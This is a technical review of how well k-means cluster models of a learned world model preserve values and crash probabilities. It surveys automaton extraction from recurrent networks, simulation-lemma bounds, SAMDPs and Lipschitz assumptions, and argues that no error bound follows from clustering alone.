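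Gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of the old memory to keep at each step, were the easiest networks to cluster, and k-means with $8n$ clusters was perfect for at least three quarters of them. Networks with unbounded activations were the hardest. The GRU result is mildly encouraging for Dreamer, whose memory is a GRU variant. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, also report that gated networks form clusters, but their evidence is partly visual. They plotted 400 hidden vectors per network with t-SNE, which distorts distances, and saw about ten groups in most plots.

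Muškardin and colleagues conclude that clusters mostly correspond to automaton states if the analyst picks a suitable algorithm and settings. They add that safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving cannot rely on this correspondence alone.

### State merging

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, by Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), compares k-means with a method that uses the network's behaviour as well as distance. The method starts from a prefix tree, like IOALERGIA, but chooses which nodes to merge by comparing the network's hidden vectors instead of observed frequencies. It merges two nodes if the network accepts both nodes' strings or rejects both, and the angle between their hidden vectors is very small. A standard algorithm then minimises the automaton. The user sets a similarity threshold instead of choosing $k$.

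The test used the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark over two symbols, with 300 strings for each extraction. State merging and k-means both found the correct automaton every time for the first six languages. The seventh contains strings of at most four alternating blocks, such as "bbabba". On this language, state merging averaged 99.6% accuracy and found the exact automaton in three of five runs. K-means with 20 clusters reached 57%, roughly chance, and its automaton had shrunk to a single state, which cannot track the number of blocks.

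The language alone does not explain this failure. In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth's *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* reported extracting the correct automata for a set of languages that included this one, using k-means with about 20 clusters. Their networks had four or five hidden units instead of 100. They also computed each transition by running the network from the cluster's centre, whereas Merrill and Tsilivis's k-means baseline took a majority vote over the cluster's members. Either difference could have affected the result, so the success or failure of k-means may not be due to the clustering alone.

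Merrill and Tsilivis also give a condition under which closeness does imply equivalence. It concerns saturated networks, in which every hidden unit sits almost at one of its two extreme values. Such a network has only finitely many distinct hidden vectors, and these are well separated. If each normalised vector, of dimension $d$, lies within $\varepsilon$ of its saturated version, then two vectors with a cosine similarity of at least $1-\kappa$ represent the same state, provided that

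$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \varepsilon\right)$$

For 100 units and the paper's setting of $\kappa = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.029, so the guarantee applies to networks already close to being finite automata.

Training for longer seems to push networks in this direction. A network for the sixth language was already perfectly accurate after two epochs (passes through the training data). After 20 epochs it was no more accurate, but the method needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton. Two networks with identical accuracy can therefore differ in how well their hidden vectors cluster.

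### Objections from the 1990s

Kolen's 1993 critique *Fool's Gold* argued that extraction methods could find finite automata where none existed. Two states are equivalent only if they respond the same way to every possible sequence of future inputs, but clustering compares only their current positions. In some networks, nearby states move apart exponentially. Kolen took a network with three hidden units and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth, they had spread across the whole region the network visits.

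One of Kolen's simpler examples shows why smaller clusters only delay the problem. The rule "double $x$ and drop the whole-number part" doubles any small difference at every step. An interval of width 0.001 therefore covers the whole range from 0 to 1 after ten steps, and one of width 0.000001 does so after 20. The rule is deterministic, but its behavior looks random to an observer who records only intervals.

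The second objection is that a system's apparent complexity depends on how the observer divides it into regions. Kolen gives the example of a point moving steadily around a circle. An observer who records only whether the point is on the left or the right obtains sequences that belong to one class of formal languages. An observer who divides the circle into three regions obtains sequences from a more complex class, even though the motion is the same. Kolen accepts that none of this matters to an engineer who wants a working automaton and discards the network afterwards. But it does matter to an analyst who checks a cluster model to learn about the world model itself.

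Zeng and colleagues found a related problem in networks that formed clear clusters on strings about as long as those in training. On longer strings, the clusters drifted into one another in 14 of 15 networks and eventually became indistinguishable. Rounding the hidden values after training did not help, and in one network it cut accuracy on the training strings from 100% to 85%. Rounding during training, which restricted the hidden units to two values, kept the states stable for strings of any length, though training took about 30% more epochs.

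Later results suggest that drift is avoidable. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise to the activation function during training. This pushed the hidden units to their extreme values, which compensated for the noise. The resulting clusters had deterministic transitions, stayed stable on arbitrarily long strings and recovered from random disturbances. Muškardin and colleagues found that ambiguity stayed constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols if the network remained accurate. Drift may well still occur in a world model that loses accuracy in long imagined rollouts, and checking a property with a 100-step limit depends on such rollouts.

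### From automata to world models

In the newest relevant study, *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) use real data rather than artificial languages. They cluster the hidden vectors of recurrent networks to build machines that rewrite strings, for example turning "run" into "runs". They train the networks on a task that mirrors the machine's structure, with a penalty that encourages the hidden vectors to settle at fixed points. Even so, k-means produces clusters whose members move to different clusters on the same symbol.

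Their repair uses the transitions that k-means ignored. If a cluster has two conflicting transitions that both occur often enough, the program trains a classifier to separate the vectors behind them and splits the cluster along that boundary. A split can create new conflicts in clusters that lead into it, so the program checks those again. If one of the conflicting transitions is rare, the program deletes it. This helps remove noise when extracting a spelling rule, but in a safety model the deleted transition may be the one that represents a crash.

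The results vary widely. The extracted machines inflected 99% of test words correctly in Chichewa and 38% in Tagalog. Hand-written rules achieved 100% in Chichewa and 78% in Tagalog. The machines' errors include errors made by the networks, so they do not measure the effect of clustering alone. Ginn and colleagues also tried two density-based clustering algorithms and found no clear benefit over k-means.

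These results carry over to a world model only to a limited extent. In the automaton studies, the correct number of states $n$ was small and known, so "eight times as many clusters as needed" had a definite meaning. Nobody knows $n$ for a robot's latent space. The networks were also much smaller than Dreamer's, with hidden layers scaled to automata of at most 72 transitions.

The most important difference is that a physical environment is continuous. A well-trained network can leave gaps between an automaton's separate states, but any boundary between clusters of car positions has to cut through a continuous range. Suppose a car moves exactly one metre per step through cells ten metres long. It is certain to leave a cell at the next step if it is in the last metre, and certain to stay if it is at the start, so $\eta_T$ is 1. Cells five or two metres long also give an $\eta_T$ of 1.

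Randomness makes these boundaries less sharp. If each step adds a normally distributed position error with a standard deviation of one metre, the probabilities of reaching any given cell from two starting points ten centimetres apart differ by at most 0.04. But dividing the space that finely is practical only in a few dimensions, because 100 cells along each of six variables would make $10^{12}$ cells. In Dreamer, only the code is random, so clusters that mainly reflect the memory can have sharp boundaries even if the environment is noisy.

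The gap between logistic regression and k-means may be the most useful finding for world models. It suggests that a latent state can contain a distinction, such as whether the road is icy, that k-means doesn't separate. The scattered maze clusters of Xia and colleagues suggest the same, since a small network could still estimate positions from the vectors. A world model has no automaton to supply labels, but a simulator can supply physical variables such as speed, distance and road condition. An analyst can train a classifier to predict these variables and use its boundaries to divide the clusters, although this preserves only the distinctions the analyst thought to label.

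## What happens to values and to the probability of reaching a bad state

K-means rarely produces clusters whose members all behave alike, so the transition probabilities in a cluster model are usually slightly wrong for many latent states. Discounting limits how much these errors can affect a value, but reachability probabilities are not discounted, so an error of one in a thousand per step can change a probability from 0 to 1 over a long enough run.

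### The value of a fixed policy

For a policy that chooses its action by cluster, as a model checker's does, let $V(z)$ be the value of latent state $z$ in the world model and $\hat V(i)$ the value of its cluster $i$ in the cluster model. Suppose that, in every latent state, the expected reward differs from the cluster's reward by at most $\varepsilon_R$, and the probabilities of the next clusters differ from the cluster model's by at most $\varepsilon_P$ in L1 error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $V_{\max} = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

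Each value is a reward plus a discounted next value. Subtracting one from the other gives three terms, where $z'$ is the next latent state and $c(z')$ its cluster:

$$V(z) - \hat V(i) = \big[r(z) - \hat r(i)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(z') - \hat V(c(z'))\big] + \gamma \sum_j \big[P(j \mid z) - \hat P(j \mid i)\big] \hat V(j)$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ over all latent states. The first term is at most $\varepsilon_R$ and the second at most $\gamma\Delta$. In the third, the probability differences add up to zero, so subtracting $V_{\max}/2$ from every $\hat V(j)$ leaves the sum unchanged. The shifted values are at most $V_{\max}/2$ in size, which limits the third term to $\gamma\varepsilon_P V_{\max}/2$. Adding the three limits and solving for $\Delta$ gives

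$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon_R + \gamma\, \varepsilon_P V_{\max}/2}{1-\gamma}$$

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning about two MDPs with the same states. Lobel and Parr (2024) reproduce the usual proof in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $V_{\max}$ is 100. If the rewards are exact and $\varepsilon_P = 0.02$, the bound is 99, so it excludes almost nothing. With $\varepsilon_P = 0.001$, the bound is about 5.

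Reward errors add much less to the bound than transition errors do. A reward error of 0.01 adds 1, while an L1 error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities adds 49.5. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the difference to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter. The bound multiplies the reward error by this horizon and the transition error by its square.

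An $\varepsilon_P$ of 0.001 is also very hard to reach. With 256 clusters, the inequality for independent samples requires about 364 million for each combination of cluster and action, 10,000 times as many as for an L1 error of 0.1. Even that many samples would remove only the sampling error. The aggregation error would remain, and the analyst does not know how large $\varepsilon_P$ is after k-means.

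### The tightest possible bound

For Dreamer's discount of 0.997 and an $\varepsilon_P$ of 0.02, the simulation lemma bounds the value error at 1,108, although no value can exceed 333. Lobel and Parr trace this excess to the proof, which adds another $\varepsilon_P/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, so that the total eventually exceeds 100%.

They instead track the overlap, the part of the probability on which the two models still agree. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_P/2$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon_P/2)^t$ is left. This leads to the bound

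$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_P/2)}$$

The result also covers cluster models. A cluster model has the same values as a process on latent states that draws the next cluster from the cluster model and then picks a member of that cluster the way the world model would. This process differs from the world model only in the probabilities of the next clusters.

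| Discount $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon_P$ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.997 | 0.001 | 333 | 55 | 47 |
| 0.997 | 0.02 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

A two-state example attains this bound, so it cannot be improved without further information. In one model, the agent stays in a state with reward 1 at every step. In the other, it moves with probability $\varepsilon_P/2$ per step to a state with reward 0 and never returns. With $\varepsilon_P = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of the starting state is 100 in the first model and about 50 in the second.

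Knowing where the misplaced probability goes can make the bound much tighter. The lecture notes *Model approximation* derive a bound by applying one step of each model to the same value function and dividing the largest difference in the results by $1-\gamma$. If the misplaced probability only moves between clusters whose values differ by at most 2, the factor $V_{\max}/2 = 50$ becomes 1, and the bound for $\varepsilon_P = 0.02$ falls from 99 to about 2. This rarely helps with crash clusters, since their values tend to be far below those of neighbouring clusters.

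### The loss from using the cluster model's best policy

The best policy in the cluster model may not be the best in the world model. Lobel and Parr show that using it in the world model, instead of the world model's own best policy, loses at most twice the bound for a fixed policy. The value of the world model's best policy differs between the two models by at most that bound. The cluster model's best policy has at least as high a value in the cluster model, and its value in the world model is lower by at most the same bound. If $\varepsilon_P = 0.001$ holds for every action and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 9.4.

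Research on state aggregation usually starts from the tolerances $\eta_R$ and $\eta_T$ for differences within a cluster, here with the same limit $\eta$ for both. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, published this bound on the loss, where $n$ is the number of original states:

$$\frac{2\eta + 2\gamma\eta(n-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

For a latent space, $n$ is astronomically large. Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018), in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, found an error in the proof and replaced the bound with a better one, where $k$ is the number of clusters:

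$$\frac{2\eta + 2\gamma\eta(k-1)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, credits them with the correction and the improvement. Even with the improvement, the bound is about 5,069 for 256 clusters, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.001$, which is about 50 times the largest possible value. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, $\eta$ would have to be about 0.000002.

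The number of clusters matters because $\eta$ limits the difference for each next cluster separately. Across 256 clusters, differences of 0.001 can add up to an L1 error of 0.256. Using more clusters may therefore make the aggregation bound worse even if it reduces $\eta$. If all members of a cluster can reach only the same ten clusters, the sum is at most 0.01, and doubling Lobel and Parr's bound gives a maximum loss of about 66.

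Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues solved several small MDPs with $\gamma = 0.95$, then merged states whose optimal action values differed by at most $\varepsilon$, a rule for which the loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. In the Taxi task, where the agent delivers passengers in a grid, merging with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.025 made the model smaller without any loss. The bound at $\varepsilon = 0.025$ is 20, which is also the largest value a state can have. With a larger $\varepsilon$, performance fell sharply. Abel and colleagues suggest that the merging had removed information the agent needed to reach the goal, and the agent earned nothing unless it reached the goal. In a random MDP with many nearly optimal policies, performance declined gradually.

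Large errors can occur even in a simple environment. Ali Taïga and colleagues give an example with three states. States 0 and 1 share a cluster, and state 2 gives the maximum reward forever. The first action can lead from state 1 to state 2 but achieves nothing in state 0. The second gives a small reward in state 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal weights for states 0 and 1, the cluster model gives the first action a value of 84 and the second a value of 5. An agent in state 0 that chooses the first action because of these values earns nothing, while the second would have earned it 10. The error of 84 is exactly the maximum that Lobel and Parr's bound allows for this case.

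### Reachability has no discount

The value bound depends on the factor $\gamma$ in front of $\Delta$. Without a discount ($\gamma = 1$), the inequality becomes $\Delta \le \Delta + \varepsilon_P/2$, which is true for every $\Delta$. The derivation therefore gives no bound on the probability of ever crashing.

The error can be bounded again if the number of steps is limited. Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest error in the probability of crashing within $t$ steps, and assume that the crash labels are correct, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, 1/2 replaces $V_{\max}/2$, and each step adds at most $\varepsilon_P/2$ to the error. Therefore, $\Delta_T \le T\varepsilon_P/2$. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument tightens this bound to $1-(1-\varepsilon_P/2)^T$. If $\varepsilon_P$ holds for every action, the same bounds apply to the maximum crash probability over all policies.

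For $\varepsilon_P = 0.002$, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps | $T\varepsilon_P/2$ | $1-(1-\varepsilon_P/2)^T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| No limit | Infinite | 1 |

Clustering can easily produce errors of this size. Suppose a car stays forever in a latent state from which it cannot crash, but the same cluster also contains states that always lead to a crash at the next step. If those states make up one in every 1,000 observations in the cluster, the counts give the whole cluster a crash probability of 0.001 per step. The car's true crash probability is 0, but the checker computes 0.095 over 100 steps and 1 without a step limit. If the query discounted the crash with $\gamma = 0.99$, the result would never exceed about 0.09, however long the run.

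The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a car crashes with probability 0.001 per step, and the analyst has 1,000 independent transitions from its cluster. The chance that none of them is a crash is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. In that case, if no other path leads to a crash, the checker computes a crash probability of exactly 0 for any number of steps. The true probability is 9.5% within 100 steps and 1 in the long run.

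After 1,000 transitions without a crash, the crash probability could still be as high as 0.003 per step at the 95% confidence level, which means a 26% chance of a crash within 100 steps. To show that the 100-step chance is below 1%, the analyst would need about 30,000 transitions without a crash for one action in one cluster.

### When a small error causes a jump

The undiscounted probabilistic bisimilarity distance measures how differently two states of a Markov chain behave, and is 0 if they are equivalent. A tiny change in transition probabilities can make it jump from 0 to 1, which is a known problem. For example, the distance between two states that are safe forever is 0. If one of them gains a crash probability of one in a billion per step, the distance becomes 1, because that state will eventually crash.

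*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) explains that such jumps make the distance unreliable when the transition probabilities are estimated from data. It defines a stricter equivalence that rules out jumps from 0 and gives an efficient algorithm to compute it. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi and Kiefer, 2026) proves that this stricter equivalence is also necessary to rule out jumps from 0, and extends the analysis to states that are not equivalent. Deciding whether the distance can jump takes little more computation than calculating the distance.

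A cluster model under a fixed policy is a Markov chain, so an analyst could apply this test to it. A positive result would mean that sufficiently small errors in the probabilities have small effects on the distance, but it would not show that the model's errors are small enough.

Reachability probabilities are less sensitive to transition errors when every run soon ends in a crash or a safe final state. If runs in the world model last $E$ steps on average, the error in the crash probability is at most $E\varepsilon_P/2$. For a lander that comes down after 20 steps on average, an $\varepsilon_P$ of 0.002 changes the crash probability by at most 0.02. But $E$ depends on the policy. A search over all policies includes those that hover for a very long time, and for these the bound is useless.

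A cluster model that estimates values accurately can still be wrong about the probability of a crash. Suppose a car earns 1 per step until it crashes, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A crash probability of 0.001 per step reduces the value from 100 to 91. A cluster model that misses this hazard therefore overestimates the value by about 10%, but it puts the probability of a crash within 1,000 steps at 0 when the true probability is 63%. The main study of clustered network activations compares values, so its results are poor evidence about the accuracy of crash probabilities.

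### Values in semi-aggregated MDPs

Baram and colleagues also built finite models from their clusters of Atari agents' activations, one each for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), and each model grouped 120,000 game states into 15 to 25 clusters.

The researchers call such a model a semi-aggregated MDP, or SAMDP. It groups time as well as states: a stay in cluster $i$ followed by a move to cluster $j$ counts as a single action, which they call a skill. For each skill they estimate the average duration $k_{ij}$ and the discounted reward $r_{ij}$ collected on the way. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of exits from $i$ that lead to $j$, the value of a cluster under the agent's policy satisfies

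$$v_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(r_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}} v_j\right)$$

They then compare these values with the network's own estimates, averaged over the states in each cluster:

$$\text{value error} = \frac{\lVert v^{\text{DQN}} - v^{\text{SAMDP}} \rVert}{\lVert v^{\text{DQN}} \rVert}$$

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), a longer account of the work, describes the two sets of values as very similar.

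As a baseline, the researchers built 10,000 models from random clusters. None scored better than their chosen model on any of four criteria: value error, the spread of states within clusters, the unpredictability of transitions, and how often the agent stays in a cluster. In an earlier workshop paper, *Visualizing Dynamics*, Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) had acknowledged that they still lacked quantitative results.

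For the value error, random clustering is a weaker baseline than it seems. Random clusters all contain much the same mix of game states, so their average values are nearly equal. If games are long and the network's estimates are right, a model built by plain counting also gives every random cluster nearly the same value, so its value error should be small. The random models probably scored worse because the researchers cleaned the data, ignoring very short stays and deleting transitions with a probability below 0.1. With 20 random clusters, most stays last one step and a typical transition has a probability of about 0.05, so these rules would have removed almost everything if they were applied to the random models too.

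The comparison is also partly circular. The researchers formed the clusters partly from the network's value estimates, so states in the same cluster tend to have similar estimates. They also used the value error to choose the number of clusters and the window width, so a low error in the chosen model is not independent evidence of its accuracy.

### What agreement with the network's estimates means

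The network estimates values from the screen, while the SAMDP computes them from counts of observed transitions and the rewards along them. If the two agree, the finite model roughly preserves the returns the network predicts under the agent's usual policy, which is useful evidence that the clusters and transitions are not arbitrary.

But both can differ from the true values in the game. Zahavy and colleagues use the network's estimates because the true values are unknown, and they found that the network assigned wrong values to the first states of a game. In Pacman, it also gave a lower value to states with a bonus box worth 100 points. They attribute this to a training rule that clipped every reward to between −1 and 1.

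The value error can also be small when the SAMDP is seriously wrong about a single cluster. Suppose the network gives 19 clusters a value of 10 and a dangerous one a value of 1. If the SAMDP gives the dangerous cluster a value of 5 and matches the network on the rest, the value error is only 0.09.

In Seaquest, a submarine must surface to refill its oxygen, but it loses a life if it surfaces without having picked up a diver. Zahavy and colleagues found that having a diver on board did not raise the network's value estimates. A cluster that mixed submarines with and without a diver could therefore match those estimates well, even though only the submarines without a diver would lose a life by surfacing.

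The SAMDP is unsuitable for a safety check for two further reasons. First, its construction deletes transitions with a probability below 0.1. If each of ten moves between clusters carries a 9% risk of losing a life, the agent has a 61% chance of losing one along the way, but the model contains none of these risks. Second, the skill "from $i$ to $j$" always ends in $j$, so a checker that maximises over skills assumes that the agent can choose any exit it has ever taken, including those it reached by luck. Baram and colleagues assumed a deterministic game and wanted a readable description of one policy, and these simplifications are reasonable for that purpose.

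### Stopping games that are going badly

A final experiment tested whether the clusters could predict poor performance. The researchers built an SAMDP from 100 games and estimated one set of transition probabilities from the highest-scoring games and another from the lowest-scoring. They then followed 60 new games and stopped any game once its transitions fitted the low-scoring set better than the high-scoring set.

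| Game | Average score, all games | Average score, games not stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | +36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | +20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | +4.7% |

Stopping games at random would leave the expected average unchanged, so the Breakout and Seaquest results suggest that the transitions carried information about the outcome. The Pacman difference is small enough to be chance. Baram and colleagues call the differences a performance gain, but the average is higher because it excludes the stopped games, not because the agent played better.

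How good the warnings were depends on how many games the rule stopped. If it stopped 20 of the 60 Breakout games, those 20 would have averaged 79 points, and the rule would have separated good games from bad ones very well. If it stopped 40, those 40 would have averaged about 240, and many of the warnings would have been false alarms.

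## Why an error bound does not follow from the clustering

The bounds on values and crash probabilities all depend on $\varepsilon_P$, the largest error in the cluster model's transition probabilities over all latent states. Running k-means and counting transitions doesn't produce this number. An analyst can derive it only from assumptions about the latent space that remain unproven for trained world models.

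### Three errors

Take a policy that picks one action per cluster. Its probability of crashing within 100 steps has four versions: $p_{\text{env}}$ in the real environment, $p_{\text{wm}}$ in the world model, $p_\infty$ in a cluster model built from unlimited imagined rollouts, and $\hat p$ in the cluster model built from the actual counts. The checker computes only $\hat p$. By the triangle inequality,

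$$|p_{\text{env}} - \hat p| \le |p_{\text{env}} - p_{\text{wm}}| + |p_{\text{wm}} - p_\infty| + |p_\infty - \hat p|$$

The terms on the right are the model error, the aggregation error and the sampling error. These errors can partly cancel. If the four probabilities are 0.03, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.038, the terms add up to 0.052, but the checker's result is off by only 0.008. A close match can therefore be a coincidence, and it may disappear when the analyst changes the policy or the property.

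*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits error in much the same way, bounding the error in a value by terms for latent abstraction, the world model and guessing which task the agent faces. Estimating the size of each term is harder. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes abstraction error as a loss that the agent incurs without knowing its size.

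| Error | What it compares | What k-means and counting provide |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The environment and the world model | Nothing beyond the world model's test error |
| Aggregation | The world model and a cluster model with unlimited data | The average squared distance to the centres |
| Sampling | Cluster models with unlimited and with actual data | A confidence interval for each probability |

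Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. In the earlier braking example, one policy's data gave a failure probability of 0.048 for a cluster containing a latent state with a failure probability of 0.30. After a million independent transitions, the 95% interval is 0.048 ± 0.0004. The interval is correct for the average over the cluster, but it excludes the true probability for that latent state.

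Counting recorded rollouts instead of imagined ones removes the world model's predictions from the calculation, but the calculation still depends on the model's encoder. If the encoder gives two different situations the same latent state, they will share a cluster no matter how the analyst groups the vectors.

### Average and worst-case distance

K-means minimises the average squared distance between latent states and their cluster centres, but a guarantee for every latent state depends on the largest distance. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 latent states, of which 9,990 lie 0.1 from the centre and 10 lie 5 away. The mean squared distance is (9,990 × 0.01 + 10 × 25)/10,000, or 0.035, so the cluster looks tight. But the 10 distant states may be the ones just before a crash, and the cluster model predicts the same future for them as for the other 9,990.

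Giving the ten latent states their own centre would lower the sum of squares by at most about 250. The best clustering places that centre elsewhere if doing so lowers the sum more. For example, a cluster of 100,000 latent states with a mean squared distance of 0.01 from its centre has a sum of squares of 1,000. If splitting that cluster removed a third of its sum, about 333, the best clustering would split it rather than give the ten their own centre.

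The average does limit how many latent states can be far from the centre. With a mean squared distance of 0.035, at most 13 of the 10,000 can lie 5 or more away. But a limit on how far any single one can lie is much weaker. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves an inequality for a measure of how differently merged states behave:

$$\text{worst case} \le \frac{\text{average}}{\mu_{\min}}$$

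Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the data distribution assigns to any state. The same reasoning applies to distances. In the example, the mean distance is 0.105 and each latent state has probability 1/10,000, so the inequality guarantees only that no distance exceeds 1,049. In a continuous space, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero and the inequality gives no bound. Rosas notes that no bound of this kind is possible without some condition on how well the distribution covers the states.

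An analyst could switch to k-centre clustering, which minimises the largest distance from any latent state to its cluster centre. This would limit the worst-case distance as well as the average, but only for the latent states in the data.

### The Lipschitz constant

A small distance is useful only if nearby latent states have similar futures. Mathematicians express this with a Lipschitz constant. A deterministic transition function $f$ has the constant $L$ if, for every action $a$ and all latent states $z$ and $z'$,

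$$\lVert f(z,a) - f(z',a) \rVert \le L\, \lVert z - z' \rVert$$

One step then multiplies the distance between two latent states by at most $L$. For random transitions, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next latent states replaces the left side of the inequality.

To see why $L$ has to be small, consider a cluster model that measures each transition from the cluster's centre. In effect, it moves the latent state to the nearest centre after every step. If that move never exceeds $r$, the distance between the model's path and the true one after $h$ steps is at most

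$$r\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for a world model's own prediction errors: they stay limited if $L$ is below 1, grow at most linearly if $L$ is 1, and can grow geometrically if it is larger. For $r = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the bound is:

| $L$ | Largest distance from the true path |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
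| 1.05 | 26 |
| 1.1 | 1,378 |

Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, measured this kind of stretching in small trained models. They took 240 random pairs of latent states, ran each pair forward for 20 steps with the same actions, and divided the final distance by the initial one. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 2.51 on average for a pendulum task, and an extra loss that rewards consistent long predictions reduced it to 1.74. For pole balancing, it stayed near 3 whatever the weight of that loss. No training run on either task brought it below 1.

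A ratio of 2.51 over 20 steps corresponds to about 1.047 per step. At that rate, a distance would grow a hundredfold in 100 steps. This is not an upper limit, because 5% of the pairs separated more, and Bhand and Joshi stress that their measure does not certify a Lipschitz constant. In a further test on videos of moving digits, the measure never fell below 1 for models with 128 latent dimensions, but it did for some with 16, without the extra loss. That is discouraging for latent states with thousands of coordinates, although Bhand and Joshi did not test Dreamer.

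The same gap appears in robotics. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) use world models to build safety filters, which override a robot's action when it looks dangerous. One of their proofs requires $\gamma L < 1$. With their training discount of $\gamma = 0.995$, $L$ would have to be below about 1.005. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this in a world model's latent space, whose continuity properties are "poorly understood in general", and that physical contact can make $L$ large. For example, two grippers can start in almost the same position, but one touches a cup and knocks it over while the other just misses it.

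Constructions with a guarantee tend to assume the condition. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2025) assumes Lipschitz dynamics, so the size of a cell limits how much transitions differ inside it. *REBA* (2026), a planning method for partly observed systems, needs a Lipschitz constant and a maximum distance between each state and the prototype that represents it. A developer can keep the Lipschitz constant $L$ small by limiting how much each network layer stretches its input, but only during training, and clustering usually starts after that.

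### Cells without data

K-means cells also cover regions without data, which do not affect where the centres go. The largest distance in the data can therefore be much smaller than the largest distance in a cell, especially in high dimensions. For example, if a memory has 512 units, each between −1 and 1, the possible memories form a cube with $2^{512}$ corners. With 256 clusters, at least one cell contains $2^{504}$ or more of these corners, wherever the centres are. A set of corners that large must include two that differ in at least 225 coordinates, which puts them at least 30 apart. A bound based on the widest cell must therefore use a width of at least 30, even if every recorded latent state lies within 0.1 of its centre.

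Most of these corners are probably memories that no rollout could produce. But to exclude them, the analyst has to know which latent states are reachable, and a finite sample of rollouts does not determine that.

### Policies that visit other states

Even if the analyst knew that the cluster model's transition probabilities were accurate on average over the behaviour policy's data, the average error could be much larger under the policy that the checker selects, because that policy may visit the same latent states in different proportions. If the ten outlying states make up 0.1% of the behaviour policy's visits to the cluster and 50% of the new policy's, their weight in the average rises by a factor of 500. An average error of 0.001 could then become 0.5.

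This factor is a density ratio, which also appears in proofs about world models. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) proves a guarantee for an average error over a distribution of starting states, using a Lipschitz constant and a density ratio. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses a behaviour policy's data to bound the average error in another policy's value, provided that the other policy stays in a defined neighbourhood of the behaviour policy. A query such as `Pmax` searches over all policies without this restriction.

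Planners that search through a world model face a similar problem. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) points out that a planner has no information about the distribution of actions in the data. If it proposes actions that were rare there, the predictions and the scores it uses to rank its options become unreliable. The paper's remedy is to train the world model so that the planner's first proposals resemble the data, but its bound covers only those proposals and a single prediction step.

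### The world model's own error

Developers measure a world model's error on test data, usually as an average over the next few steps. The largest error can be much higher than this average, for the same reason as in k-means, and several recent experiments suggest that the average is a poor guide even to practical performance.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one world model on a navigation task with two rooms. It expresses the one-step error relative to a forecast that nothing moves, so lower is better. In the longer of two step budgets, the results were:

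| One-step error | Plans that reached a distant goal |
|---|---|
| 0.829 | 80% |
| 0.410 | 14% |
| 0.116 | 26% |

The least accurate predictor was by far the best for planning. The paper does not establish why, and it limits the finding to this task, planner and type of model.

One likely reason for such mismatches is that a planner depends on the differences between actions. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) splits the prediction error into a part that is the same for every action and a part that varies by action. In the model it studies most closely, the common part made up 62% to 89% of the initial error. Reducing that part improves the test score without helping the planner choose. A model checker that maximises over actions also depends on the differences between them.

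Rare but decisive events are another reason an error bound does not follow. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) finds that planning success is only weakly related to total prediction error but closely related to error on the variables that affect the decision. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tests a planner on familiar data, data from random actions, and scenes with changed colours and shapes. Performance drops substantially outside the training distribution, but the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlap, so a threshold on the error could not separate them.

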